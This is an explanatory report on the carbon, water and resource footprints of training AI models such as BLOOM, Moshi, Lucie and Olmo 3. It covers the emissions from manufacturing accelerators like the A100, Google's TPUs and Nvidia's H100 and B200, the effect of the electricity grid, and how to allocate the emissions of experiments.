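| Solid-state drives | 12.7 t | 0.44 |
| Power supplies | 8.5 t | 2.89 |
| Processors, cases and the rest | 6.1 t | 1.25 |
| Total | 105 t | 7.95 |

Memory comes close to the GPUs in manufacturing emissions because each server has 32 memory modules and only eight GPUs. Counting only the GPUs would miss 60% of these emissions. Power supplies rank first in resource use, but the comparison is somewhat biased against them because the GPU figure covers only minerals and metals, while the figures for the other components include fossil resources.

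Running the machines adds only 0.25 kg of the 8.2 kg total, so manufacturing causes 97% of the depletion, and cleaner electricity would barely reduce it. López-Rauhut and colleagues equate the total to making about 6,600 smartphones. That is modest for one project, but it would not appear in a carbon report.

The electricity figure is uncertain because Kyutai had recorded hours, not power. López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power. They estimated the power used by fans, network cards and other parts by subtracting their estimates for the GPUs, processors and memory from the server's maximum power. With cooling and other overheads, the total comes to 2.3 times the GPUs' rated power. The measured figure for BLOOM's cluster, including its cooling, was 1.3 times. The machines differ, but a gap this large suggests that the estimate for Moshi is too high.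 At the BLOOM ratio, Moshi's operational emissions would be about 120 tonnes instead of 213.

### How much data storage adds

Storage probably adds a few percent to the footprint of training a text model. During BLOOM's training, storage, network and cooling together drew 27 of the 200 kilowatts, which caused about 4.3 tonnes of emissions over the run, so electricity for storage alone caused less than 9% of the 50.5-tonne total. For Moshi, manufacturing the drives inside the servers accounts for 4% of the total. Electricity for separate storage, networking and management machines, including their cooling, accounts for at most another 7%. These limits are consistent with the IEA's figure for storage, which averages about 5% of a data center's electricity.

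BLOOM's 1.6 terabytes of training text would fit on one of the larger drives in Moshi's servers, and making such a drive emits about 72 kg. Audio takes far more space. Kyutai trained Moshi on seven million hours of it, which would fill about 1.2 petabytes, or some 315 drives, if stored uncompressed at 24,000 samples a second. Counting nine months of the drives' four-year life would add about 4 tonnes of manufacturing emissions, a little over 1% of Moshi's footprint. Storing backup copies or video would multiply this.

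Most reports leave out storage because nobody records how much each project used. Job logs list GPU-hours, but a storage system serves many projects at once and keeps running after a job ends, and a dataset may later be used for other models. AFNOR's method divides the impact of an existing dataset by an estimate of how often people will download it over its lifetime, which is reasonable but hard to do well. López-Rauhut and colleagues excluded the collection, processing and storage of data because they lacked detailed information.

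Lucie's assessment includes the manufacture of storage equipment and its operation during training. But a single rate per GPU-hour allocates the footprint of storage by computing time, so a project that keeps huge archives is assigned the same footprint as one that uses as many GPU-hours but deletes its data. MesoNET, a network of French regional computing centres, has tested a method that calculates separate rates for an hour of computing and for storing a gigabyte for a year. To estimate the footprint of its storage, a developer would need to know only how much data it stored and for how long.

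### What the French grid does to the totals

French electricity is low-carbon because most of it comes from nuclear and hydroelectric plants. The next table shows what the emissions of BLOOM and Moshi would be on an average American grid, with a carbon intensity of about 385 grams per kilowatt-hour and everything else unchanged.

| Model and grid | Operational | Embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
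| BLOOM, France | 39 t | 11 t | 22% |
| BLOOM, US average | 266 t | 11 t | 4% |
| Moshi, France | 213 t | 105 t | 33% |
| Moshi, US average | 2,010 t | 105 t | 5% |
| Lucie 7B, France | about 10.5 t | about 10.5 t | about 50% |

On the American grid, BLOOM's footprint would be five and a half times as large as on the French grid, and Moshi's nearly seven times. The share from manufacturing hardware would fall to about a twentieth. The finding that manufacturing causes a fifth to a half of the footprint therefore applies to models trained in France or other places with clean grids, not to one trained in Texas.

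Because grids differ, one model can also use less electricity than another yet emit more. Meta's OPT, which is almost the same size as BLOOM, used 324 MWh for its training computation compared with BLOOM's 433, but emitted 70 tonnes compared with BLOOM's 25. Meta's researchers addressed this problem in *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on their first Llama models, by applying the average carbon intensity of the US grid to every model they compared. This raises their figure for BLOOM from 27 tonnes to about 180. The method compares the models' electricity use fairly, but it overstates BLOOM's actual emissions.

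*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates training footprints from limited public information. Its method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. The error was easy to spot because BLOOM's true location and a detailed count were public. Most commercial models have no comparable public data to check an estimate against.

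Low-carbon electricity can still consume a lot of water. López-Rauhut and colleagues calculated that developing Moshi in Poland, which relies heavily on coal, would have produced 15 times the operational emissions but consumed 6.9 million litres of water instead of the 18.5 million in France. Nearly all of the French total evaporates at power plants. That total assumes 3.34 litres per kilowatt-hour of French electricity, but Lucie's assessment cites 0.86 for the same country and year. At the lower rate, Moshi's water use in France would fall to about 5.5 million litres, and developing it in Poland might not have saved water.

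### Whether these counts can stand for commercial models

The open models' totals can't be generalized to other models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 15,000 tonnes, some 300 times BLOOM's full footprint and 700 times Lucie's. Even Mistral AI, a French company, reported 20,400 tonnes for training and using its Mistral Large 2, in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*. The three open models also came from developers that had unusually clean electricity and were willing to open their records. A developer with a large footprint has less reason to open its records, so the best-documented models are probably cleaner than most.

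Public funding also affects the hardware count. Jean Zay's operator assumed six years of use for BLOOM's machines and ten for Lucie's. A company competing to train the largest model may replace its accelerators much sooner or leave some idle. For Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed four years at 60% use, then varied both numbers. The project's footprint would be 245 tonnes if the machines lasted eight years at 100% use, and 494 tonnes if they lasted three years at 30% use.

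The hardware rates per GPU-hour are more useful than the totals or the percentages. Manufacturing is about 10 grams per GPU-hour for BLOOM, 18 for Lucie and 32 for Moshi. Most of the spread comes from the assumed hardware lifetimes, the figures used for each component and the choice of which equipment to count. A company could multiply its own GPU-hours by a rate in this range, then add the emissions from its electricity, calculated from the local grid's carbon intensity. At 100 million GPU-hours, the hardware would account for 1,000 to 3,200 tonnes, so it would be wrong to count it as zero even though the range is wide.

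Any public or private operator with a meter could measure idle power as Luccioni and colleagues did, but would have to take some servers out of service for a while.

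## The emissions of making Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPUs

The hardware rates for BLOOM, Lucie and Moshi start from an estimate of the emissions from making one accelerator. Researchers mostly had to guess this number until 2025, when three better sources appeared. A university-led team took apart Nvidia's A100, the GPU that trained BLOOM, and estimated that making one card emits 128 kg of CO2e. Google published figures for five versions of its TPU, ranging from 208 to 585 kg per chip, or 327 to 884 kg with a share of the server included. Nvidia published footprint sheets for two newer products. Embodied emissions are about a tenth of an accelerator's lifetime total on an average grid, but can be more than half on very clean electricity.

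### Where the emissions arise

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a fabrication plant, machines build circuits on the wafer layer by layer, by adding material, etching it and cleaning the surface. This takes a great deal of electricity, much of which comes from coal and gas in Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the most advanced plants are. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Google's study of its TPUs, reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes processors for Nvidia, attributes about half of its emissions to the energy it buys. Some of the rest comes from fluorinated gases, which plants use to etch wafers and clean the machines. A kilogram of such a gas can warm the climate as much as several tonnes of CO2, so a chip's footprint also depends on how much of the gas the plant destroys before it escapes.

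Making the memory can cause more emissions than making the processor. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) assume in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* that a square centimetre of silicon holds about 1.9 gigabytes. At that density, the 80 gigabytes of memory in Nvidia's H100 take up about 43 square centimetres, while the processor takes up about 8.

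Another factory then packages the processor and memory together on a separate piece of silicon that connects them. The circuit board, heatsink, host server and transport add more emissions. Making a TPU v5e machine, which has eight chips and a server, emits 2,277 kg. Moving it to a data center emits another 471 kg, largely because the chips and boards travel by air.

### Taking apart an A100

For *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues got broken A100 cards from cloud companies. They separated the parts, used hot sulfuric acid to expose some of the chips for measurement, and ground up samples to identify their elements. They then looked up the impacts of each material and process in commercial databases.

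The processor and its memory account for 82% of the 128 kg, the circuit board for 6% and the heatsink for 4%. Disposal and delivery by air raise the total to 141 kg.

Falk and colleagues estimated 16 kinds of environmental impact from training BLOOM in France and GPT-4 in Iowa. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training time, so the researchers used a leaked estimate of 57 million GPU-hours. They counted only the GPU cards, not the servers or cooling, and assumed that each card ran continuously at its full 400 watts for three years. On these assumptions, electricity caused 97% of GPT-4's climate impact.

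Manufacturing matters much more for other kinds of harm. For GPT-4, it caused 94% of the cancer-related toxicity, 81% of the freshwater eutrophication (nutrient pollution that feeds algae) and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. For BLOOM, it also caused 83% of the damage to the ozone layer and 57% of the non-cancer toxicity. According to the abstract, manufacturing dominates six categories for GPT-4, but the main text mentions only four.

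The heatsink, which is 98% copper, causes only 4% of the card's manufacturing emissions but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity and 80% of the mineral depletion. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) found 32 elements in the same model of card and concluded that heavy metals make up about 90% of the hardware.

The people most exposed to this pollution live near mines, smelters and chip factories, and many of them have little access to the AI services that the hardware runs. But the percentages don't show how many people get sick. The method treats a toxic release in a desert much like one beside a town, and even a 94% share is a small amount of harm if the total is small.

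The carbon figure is also less certain than the careful dismantling suggests. Measuring the card's materials changed the carbon figure by less than 2%, though it raised the estimate of mineral depletion by a third. When Falk and colleagues used a different database for the processor and memory, the climate result for those parts differed by about 50%. The main uncertainty is therefore how much a factory emits per square centimetre of silicon, which can't be measured by dismantling a card.

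### Google's count for five TPUs

Google had better access to that information. Schneider and colleagues, who all work there, combined chip sizes, the share of usable chips per wafer and suppliers' gas-destruction rates with a computer model of a fabrication plant from imec, a Belgian research centre. They also measured the power of Google's deployed TPUs and assumed each machine lasts six years. The figures below are in kilograms of CO2e per chip, except in the last column.

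| TPU and year | Chip, with transport | Share of server | Share of building | Electricity, local grids | Grams per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i, 2020 | 208 | 119 | 59 | 3,137 | 1,043 |
| v5e, 2023 | 238 | 106 | 59 | 3,104 | 896 |
| v6e, 2024 | 323 | 260 | 109 | 5,759 | 354 |
| v4, 2020 | 366 | 210 | 117 | 6,187 | 788 |
| v5p, 2023 | 585 | 299 | 218 | 11,532 | 663 |

The last column shows compute carbon intensity, Google's new measure, which divides all the emissions by the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs. It fell by two thirds from v4i to v6e, even though a v6e has 79% higher embodied emissions. Much of that increase comes from the host server, which has three times as much memory as the v5e's. Memory accounts for about 38% of manufacturing emissions on average across the five machines.

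Google also uses the measure to estimate that training GPT-3 on TPU v4 would emit 107 tonnes, including 25 tonnes of embodied emissions. That is about a fifth of the usual estimate of 552 tonnes, but the two aren't directly comparable because Google's figure gives credit for its clean-energy contracts. Using local grid emissions and counting only electricity, as the older estimate did, the total would be about 223 tonnes.

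Average efficiency across Google's fleet can overstate the gain for a particular job. Schneider and colleagues ran two training jobs on both v5e and v6e. Emissions per training step were 39% lower on v6e for one job and 27% lower for the other, while the fleet measure was about 60% lower. Part of the fleet's improvement may come from lower power use when chips are idle.

### Nvidia's sheets and the rough factors

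Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight GPUs, the chips that connect them and their cooling parts, but not the rest of the server. Nvidia published a similar summary for the B200, the next generation. The consultancy WSP calculated both footprints for Nvidia, and a third party reviewed the calculations.

| Emissions from making | H100 board | B200 board |
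|---|---|---|
| Memory | 546 kg | 1,123 kg |
| Processors and other integrated circuits | 332 kg | 643 kg |
| Cooling parts | 230 kg | 267 kg |
| Everything else, including assembly | 204 kg | 241 kg |
| Total | 1,312 kg | 2,274 kg |
| Per GPU | 164 kg | 284 kg |

Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* highlights a 24% reduction in embodied emissions between the two boards "across large AI workloads". That reduction is per unit of work. Making a B200 board produces 73% more emissions, but its peak speed is 2.25 times as high, so emissions per operation fall by about 23%.

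Morrison and colleagues had no manufacturing data from chipmakers for their Olmo 3 study. It is no longer true that GPU makers disclose nothing, since Nvidia published a sheet in 2025 for the H100, which Olmo 3 ran on. But the sheets cover only carbon and omit the chip sizes and emission factors an outsider would need to repeat the calculation. Nvidia's report mentions only these two sheets, and the company doesn't appear to have published any for its newer rack systems, such as GB200 and Vera Rubin. Google Cloud has applied its own method to a newer TPU, Ironwood.

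The Olmo 3 estimate of 456 kg per accelerator is reasonably plausible. It is nearly three times Nvidia's 164 kg, but within Google's range of 327 to 884 kg for a chip and its share of a server.

Other rough factors were right partly by luck. The BLOOM study used 150 kg per GPU, and Schneider and colleagues point out that the original source called this an "arbitrary carbon footprint value". The 150 kg figure turned out to be close to the A100 result but well below the figures for TPUs. Researchers at Meta took their estimate for a whole GPU server, 1,808 kg, from the footprint of an Apple desktop computer. Google's TPU machines average 1.7 times that figure.

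Morand and colleagues calculate a card's emissions from the size of its processor and the amount of memory, plus a fixed 33 kg for everything else. For an H100, the formula gives about 197 kg, 20% above Nvidia's figure. But it assigns about 147 kg to memory, compared with Nvidia's 68 kg, and 16 kg to the processor, compared with Nvidia's roughly 42 kg for all integrated circuits. Its emissions factor for processors comes from Intel chips made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, which had much coarser circuits. These differences partly cancel out for the H100 but wouldn't for a B200, whose memory alone would come to 331 kg.

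### How lifetime and utilisation change the rate

The amortised rate depends on how long an accelerator lasts and how much of that time it is in use:

*Embodied emissions per GPU-hour = emissions per GPU ÷ (lifetime in hours × share of hours in use)*

The rate calculated from the A100's 141 kg varies widely with the assumptions. The 50% utilisation in the third row comes from *How Green Can AI Be?* (Morand, Ligozat and Névéol, 2024). The last row combines the shortest lifetime and lowest utilisation that Falk and colleagues tested for the A100.

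| Assumption | Useful hours | Grams per GPU-hour | 57 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years, 85% in use (BLOOM study) | 44,676 | 3.2 | 180 t |
| Three years, always in use (A100 study) | 26,280 | 5.4 | 306 t |
| Three years, 50% in use | 13,140 | 10.7 | 612 t |
| One year, 50% in use | 4,380 | 32.2 | 1,835 t |

Manufacturing emissions are the same 141 kg in every row. A shorter lifetime raises total emissions only if the owner buys a replacement sooner. Full use for three years is optimistic, as Falk and colleagues acknowledge, because machines fail and sit idle between jobs. Heavy use also heats the chips and can wear them out faster, so an owner may not get both high utilisation and a long lifetime.

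### A tenth of the footprint or more than half

Researchers disagree about whether making the hardware matters much for the climate. The answer depends mostly on the electricity, as these figures for a TPU v6e over six years show:

| How Google counts the electricity | Grams per kWh | Operational | Embodied | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local grids | 366 | 5,759 kg | 692 kg | 11% |
| Clean energy matched hour by hour | 212 | 3,305 kg | 692 kg | 17% |
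| Clean energy matched over the year | 135 | 2,141 kg | 692 kg | 24% |
| Hypothetical 90% clean supply | 31 | 509 kg | 692 kg | 58% |

Google therefore advises chip designers to reduce electricity use first, which is sensible for most data centers today. For a data center in France or Sweden, it makes more sense to buy fewer machines and keep them longer.

Accounting rules cause another part of the disagreement. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, the Google researchers contrast their result with a 2021 paper that used reports from Facebook and Google and concluded that most emissions at cloud companies come from construction and hardware. Company reports count all the emissions from making a machine in the year of purchase, while a life-cycle assessment spreads them over the machine's life. In the first year, a company would report 583 kg of hardware emissions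 for a v6e and its share of the server, and about 357 kg from electricity, counted with annual contracts. Hardware makes up 62% of that year's total but 21% of the total over six years. If a company keeps expanding, its reports will include many machines in their first year.

As data centers buy cleaner power, the factories' electricity matters more. Nvidia's 20 largest manufacturing suppliers in East Asia get only about 24% of theirs from renewable sources, according to Greenpeace's *NVIDIA's FY2026 sustainability report reveals Scope 3 emissions have nearly tripled*. Nvidia's Scope 3 emissions rose from 3.6 million tonnes in fiscal 2024 to 10.7 million in fiscal 2026, which Greenpeace attributes mainly to suppliers. Nvidia sold far more hardware, but in fiscal 2026 it also switched from estimating key components' emissions from spending to using suppliers' own data, so part of the increase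 could come from the change of method.

### When a new chip repays its manufacture

A more efficient chip saves electricity, but it lowers total emissions only after those savings offset the emissions from manufacturing it. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* for a server like those in university labs. They used a power meter to compare eight GPUs on the same image-recognition training. They then calculated what a lab would have emitted from 2021 to 2026 if it had started with a GPU from 2019 and trained on the same number of images every day.

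| Choice in Germany | Old GPU busy 30% of the time | Old GPU busy 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old GPU | 1,956 kg | 3,872 kg |
| Replace it in 2021 | 1,958 kg | 3,373 kg |
| Replace it in 2021 and again in 2024 | 2,146 kg | 3,482 kg |
| Replace the GPU and the whole server both times | 4,506 kg | 5,842 kg |

Making the first new GPU emitted 253 kg. In the busy lab, it saved about 750 kg of electricity emissions over six years, so it offset its manufacturing emissions in roughly two. In the less busy lab, this took the full six years. Making the second new GPU emitted 227 kg, and by the end of 2026 it had saved only about 118 kg, even in the busy lab. On a grid with less than a third of Germany's carbon intensity, such as Sweden's, even the busy lab's first upgrade would not have offset its manufacturing emissions within six years. In Poland, upgrades saved up to 1.2 tonnes.

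These savings disappear if the lab uses the faster GPU to do more work. Keeping each new GPU busy 90% of the time would have added 4.7 tonnes in Germany and 8.9 tonnes in Poland. Free software updates reduced emissions more than most of the GPU upgrades did. Without the updates, the labs that kept the old GPU would have emitted 23% to 35% more. No upgrade reduced metal depletion, because nearly all of it comes from manufacturing.

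A data center runs its chips harder than a lab does, so a replacement can offset the emissions from its manufacture sooner. By a rough calculation from Google's fleet averages, the work that one v6e chip does in six years would emit about 14,450 kg on v5e chips, compared with 5,759 kg on the v6e. Replacing the v5e chips would therefore save about 1,450 kg a year and offset the 583 kg from making the v6e and its share of the server in five months. The training job with the smaller gain used only about 26% less energy on the v6e, and at that rate the offset takes 21 months. With Google's hypothetical 90% clean supply, the two periods become nearly five years and about 21 years. These estimates assume that the old chips stop running. If the company keeps them for other work, the new ones add to total emissions.

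### What the counts still leave out

The A100 study and Nvidia's sheets leave out buildings. Google includes a rough estimate for them, which spreads construction emissions over 20 years and divides them among machines by electricity use. Buildings make up 15% to 20% of Google's embodied emissions. Google leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage.

Memory is the largest source of emissions on Nvidia's sheets and probably one of the least certain. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, but doesn't list it among the components for which suppliers provided their own data. The company says such data cover over 90% of each board by weight. Weight is a poor guide to emissions, because memory chips are lighter than copper heatsinks but cause more.

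Disposal adds little to the carbon figures. Nvidia excludes it, and Google estimates that recycling could offset up to 4% of embodied emissions but claims no credit for this. Disposal matters more for pollution. In the A100 study, it causes about a third of a card's toxicity to freshwater life when the card runs on French electricity. This estimate is probably too low, because the study's databases cover only legal waste treatment, and much of the world's electronic waste ends up in informal dumps and workshops.

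## The experiments behind Olmo 3's final training run

Experiments and failed runs account for 65% of the footprint of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, while hardware manufacturing accounts for only 4%. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 12.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and emitted 4,251 tonnes of CO2e. The runs that produced the released models emitted 647 tonnes of that. Most developers who publish a footprint include only such runs, and some don't report GPU-hours for the other runs either. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for a model's "released lineage", a total that excludes tests, discarded runs and retries.

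### From sensor readings to 12.3 GWh

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with two main variants. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. The institute trained them all on Nvidia H100s in Texas. Morrison and colleagues applied the usual formula to sub-second readings of GPU power, using a server overhead of 1.74, a PUE of 1.2 and grid emissions of 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour. They estimate that the final runs used 1,947 MWh and caused 647 tonnes of emissions.

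Frequent readings are useful because power draw varies a lot. Pretraining drew 620 to 649 watts per GPU, but preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, drew only 272 to 361. Power can also change within seconds. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Strubell and four others found that during the training of an earlier Olmo model, it fell from over 600 watts to about 100 whenever the program saved a copy of the model. They warn that sudden swings are hard for the grid to handle, because the power stations that can respond quickly mostly burn fossil fuels.

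The multipliers are less certain than the readings. The GPUs used about 5.9 GWh, and the two multipliers add the other 6.4 GWh. The overhead multiplier of 1.74, from Epoch AI, assumes peak load, so it probably underestimates the overhead of servers whose fans and processors keep running while their GPUs are mostly idle. Without this multiplier, the project's total would be about 2,500 tonnes.

| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Emissions | Share |
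|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | 647 t | 15% |
| Development | 6.85 million | 2,757 t | 65% |
| Data generation | 4.87 million | 675 t | 16% |
| Making the hardware | | 172 t | 4% |
| Total | 13.2 million | 4,251 t | 100% |

Morrison and colleagues say that reporting only the final runs understates the footprint about fivefold. The final runs account for 647 tonnes, and adding development brings the total to 3,404 tonnes. When data generation and hardware are also included, the understatement is 6.6-fold.

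The figure for data generation is the weakest of the operational ones. The team used Frontier, an American government supercomputer in Tennessee, to write artificial training examples and remove problems that the model solved too easily. Morrison and colleagues assumed that each half of an AMD chip in Frontier drew 200 watts. Their 675-tonne figure also matches a calculation that applies the Texas data center's PUE and carbon intensity to Frontier. The hardware rate also comes from elsewhere, the BLOOM study's estimate for a different server.

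### Why development took 82% of the GPU-hours

Apart from data generation, the project used 8.34 million GPU-hours, and development took 82.2% of them. The share was high at every stage:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% |
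| Preference tuning | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% |

Experiments account for a smaller share of computing in pretraining than in any other stage because the final pretraining runs are so large. The 32B model's run alone took 1.05 million GPU-hours, which is too much computing to repeat dozens of times. All the pretraining experiments together used as much computing as 2.7 such runs.

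In mid-training, developers continue training a model on a smaller collection of text chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tested individual data sources and then tried candidate mixtures in larger runs. One final mid-training run of the 32B model took about 14,500 GPU-hours. The experiments for mid-training and for training on long documents together used as much computing as 166 such runs.

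Morrison and colleagues compare the 82% with about 50% for the earlier Olmo models and attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages. But the 50% is the ratio of development emissions (159 tonnes) to final-run emissions (312 tonnes). Development accounted for about a third of the combined emissions. Measured in GPU-hours, as the 82% is, development's share for the earlier models was about 41%, so the share doubled.

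The extra stages explain little of this increase. Without fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, development would still account for 79% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours. Most of the increase came from pretraining and data experiments. Some may also come from how researchers classify runs, because the earlier count included six unreleased experimental models among the final runs. Moving them to development would raise development's share of emissions in that count from 34% to 40%.

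The same omission makes AI models look cheap to develop. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32B Think model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. They explain that this figure mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already worked out. At the same price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family would cost $16.7 million.

### The cost of training a model to reason

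Both variants of a given size start from the same base model, but the Think models go through much more reinforcement learning in post-training. During this training, the model writes answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and a program scores them. A separate group of GPUs then adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Generating answers took 87% of the electricity for the 32B Think model's own post-training. The Think models' answers averaged over 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest reached 32,768. The GPUs that adjust the model processed 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think, 33 times as many as for 32B Instruct.

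| Final runs | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base, 32B | 1,515 MWh | 503 t |
| Shared base, 7B | 315 MWh | 105 t |
| Post-training, 32B Think | 98.5 MWh | 32.7 t |
| Post-training, 32B Instruct | 5.7 MWh | 1.9 t |
| Post-training, 7B Think | 8.5 MWh | 2.8 t |
| Post-training, 7B Instruct | 4.6 MWh | 1.5 t |

The study's best-known result is that post-training the 32B Think model used 17 times as much electricity as post-training 32B Instruct. For the 7B models, Think used 1.8 times as much as Instruct.

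The factor of 17 also leaves out a stage the two variants share, in which the team fine-tuned the base model on examples of step-by-step reasoning. This stage used about 25 MWh for the 32B model. Training only the Instruct model with the same recipe would still have required it. Counting it for both variants lowers the factor to 4.

Measurement error is a smaller concern. The electricity used to generate answers was estimated at an assumed 600 watts per GPU rather than metered, but the assumption affects both variants. At 400 watts, the factor would be about 16 instead of 17.

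Pretraining used 89% of the electricity in the final runs, while the variants' separate post-training used only 6%. A developer making just one 32B model would have used about 6% more electricity in the final runs by choosing Think over Instruct. In return, reinforcement learning improved the Olmo 3 models' scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning.

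When experiments are included, post-training's share of the project's GPU-hours rises to 21%, with reinforcement learning alone accounting for 17%. Post-training also used the data from Frontier, and including that would bring its share of the project's operational emissions to roughly a third. Morrison and colleagues expect post-training's share to grow as developers train models to use tools and carry out long tasks, because each attempt then produces more text.

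### Whether companies experiment as much

Large AI companies don't publish logs like these, but their finances give some idea of how they divide their research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this division for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate of about $5 billion in 2024.

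They calculated the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each released model. Dividing that number by the speed a GPU achieves in practice gives GPU-hours, which they multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched spending to models released about three months later, since companies pay for the computing before the release.

| Developer or models | Final runs' share | Measured by |
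|---|---|---|
| Earlier Olmo models | 59% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | Estimated spending |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% | Estimated spending |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Estimated spending |

The companies' research spending includes data generation. With data generation included for Olmo 3 as well, the final runs used 16% of its electricity, which is within the companies' range of 10% to 23%. Olmo 3's percentage also falls within that range without data generation, so the institute's heavy experimentation doesn't look unusual.

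But the company percentages are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only estimate its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's disclosed spending also leaves out research on computers the company owns.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation and emissions. Denain and Wu note that experiments leave GPUs idle more often, so a dollar spent on research may buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. This implies that the gap between development and final runs would be narrower if measured in operations, although Morrison and colleagues cite it as a reason to think the gap would be even wider. Idle GPUs also draw less power, which may be why development took 82.2% of Olmo 3's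 GPU-hours but 80.9% of its GPU energy.

Smaller projects vary even more. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, ran over 100 experiments for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 and had to restart the main run after a fault. *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that experiments and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37% of the pretraining total. That is far below Olmo 3's share, though Hugging Face counted no post-training and already had a working recipe from its previous model. For the speech model Moshi, the final runs accounted for less than 4% of the project's total. Multiplying a published footprint by five therefore gives a reasonable guess for a large language model with a new recipe, but it could be badly wrong for any particular one.

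### Which model the experiments belong to

Even with complete records, each model's share of this footprint depends on how the emissions from shared training are divided. Post-training the 32B Instruct model emitted 1.9 tonnes. Its total is 505 tonnes if it includes all the emissions from the base model it shares with the Think model, or 253 tonnes if the two models split those emissions equally. All three figures are defensible, and none includes any experiments.

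The simplest way to account for the experiments is to divide their footprint among the models in the release. If the split is proportional to each model's final run, every model's footprint becomes 5.3 times as large. This matches how the money was spent, since the institute ran the experiments to build Olmo 3. But some of what the team learned about data and training methods will also help with later models, just as Google could reuse the Evolved Transformer after one compute-intensive search.

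A developer could therefore assign part of the experiments' emissions to later models. Assigning half of Olmo 3's development emissions this way would reduce its development footprint from 2,757 to about 1,380 tonnes. But at release, nobody knows which lessons will turn out to be useful or how many successors there will be. A company that wanted to report lower emissions could keep assigning them to models it had not yet built.

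The third option is to count experiments in the company's yearly total and leave them out of model footprints. That total includes each experiment once, whether or not it led to a product. This is the best of the three options for judging harm to the climate, because the emissions cause the same warming whichever model they are assigned to. It is much less useful to a customer choosing between two models.

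In *Position*, a paper that calls for life-cycle assessments of AI models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that what to count depends on the purpose of the count. A developer might want the footprint of a whole model family, while a user might want the footprint of a batch of requests, including a small share of the training and experiments. They acknowledge that researchers have not settled how best to divide hardware emissions among jobs.

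Experiments can also benefit competitors. The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's data, code and intermediate versions, so other developers can skip some of the work. Their footprints will then be smaller partly because the institute added to its own by running the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among companies, expecting those behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

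Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report each stage separately or at least to say how many times larger development was than the final runs. Olmo 3's development emissions were 4.3 times those of its final runs. This kind of reporting is probably the most practical solution for now, because it lets readers choose how to divide the experiments and requires only totals from job logs that most developers already keep.

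### Models built from open models

The allocation problem also arises after an open model is released, because other people go on training it. They fine-tune it for a new task, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a voluntary system for tracking the footprint of these derivatives. Each model's page would list the hardware, hours, location, estimated carbon and water, and the model it came from. A public dashboard could then add up the footprint of a base model and its derivatives, counting the base model once because each entry covers only the additional training.

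Very little of this information exists now. Raza and colleagues checked ten model pages on Hugging Face. The pages for four of the five base models listed GPU-hours and carbon emissions, but none of the pages for the five derivatives listed GPU-hours, energy or emissions. All ten pages named the model each one was built from, so the links between models are already recorded.

The case for urgency is weaker. Raza and colleagues claim that the derivatives of Meta's Llama 3 used 0.5 to 3 times as much computing as the base models, which took 7.7 million GPU-hours. They base this on 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each. Even if every one had used 500, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the base models' computing. Matching the base models would take 15,400 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. It would take about 1.9 million fine-tunes the size of their small example,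 which runs for four hours on one GPU and emits 0.7 kg.

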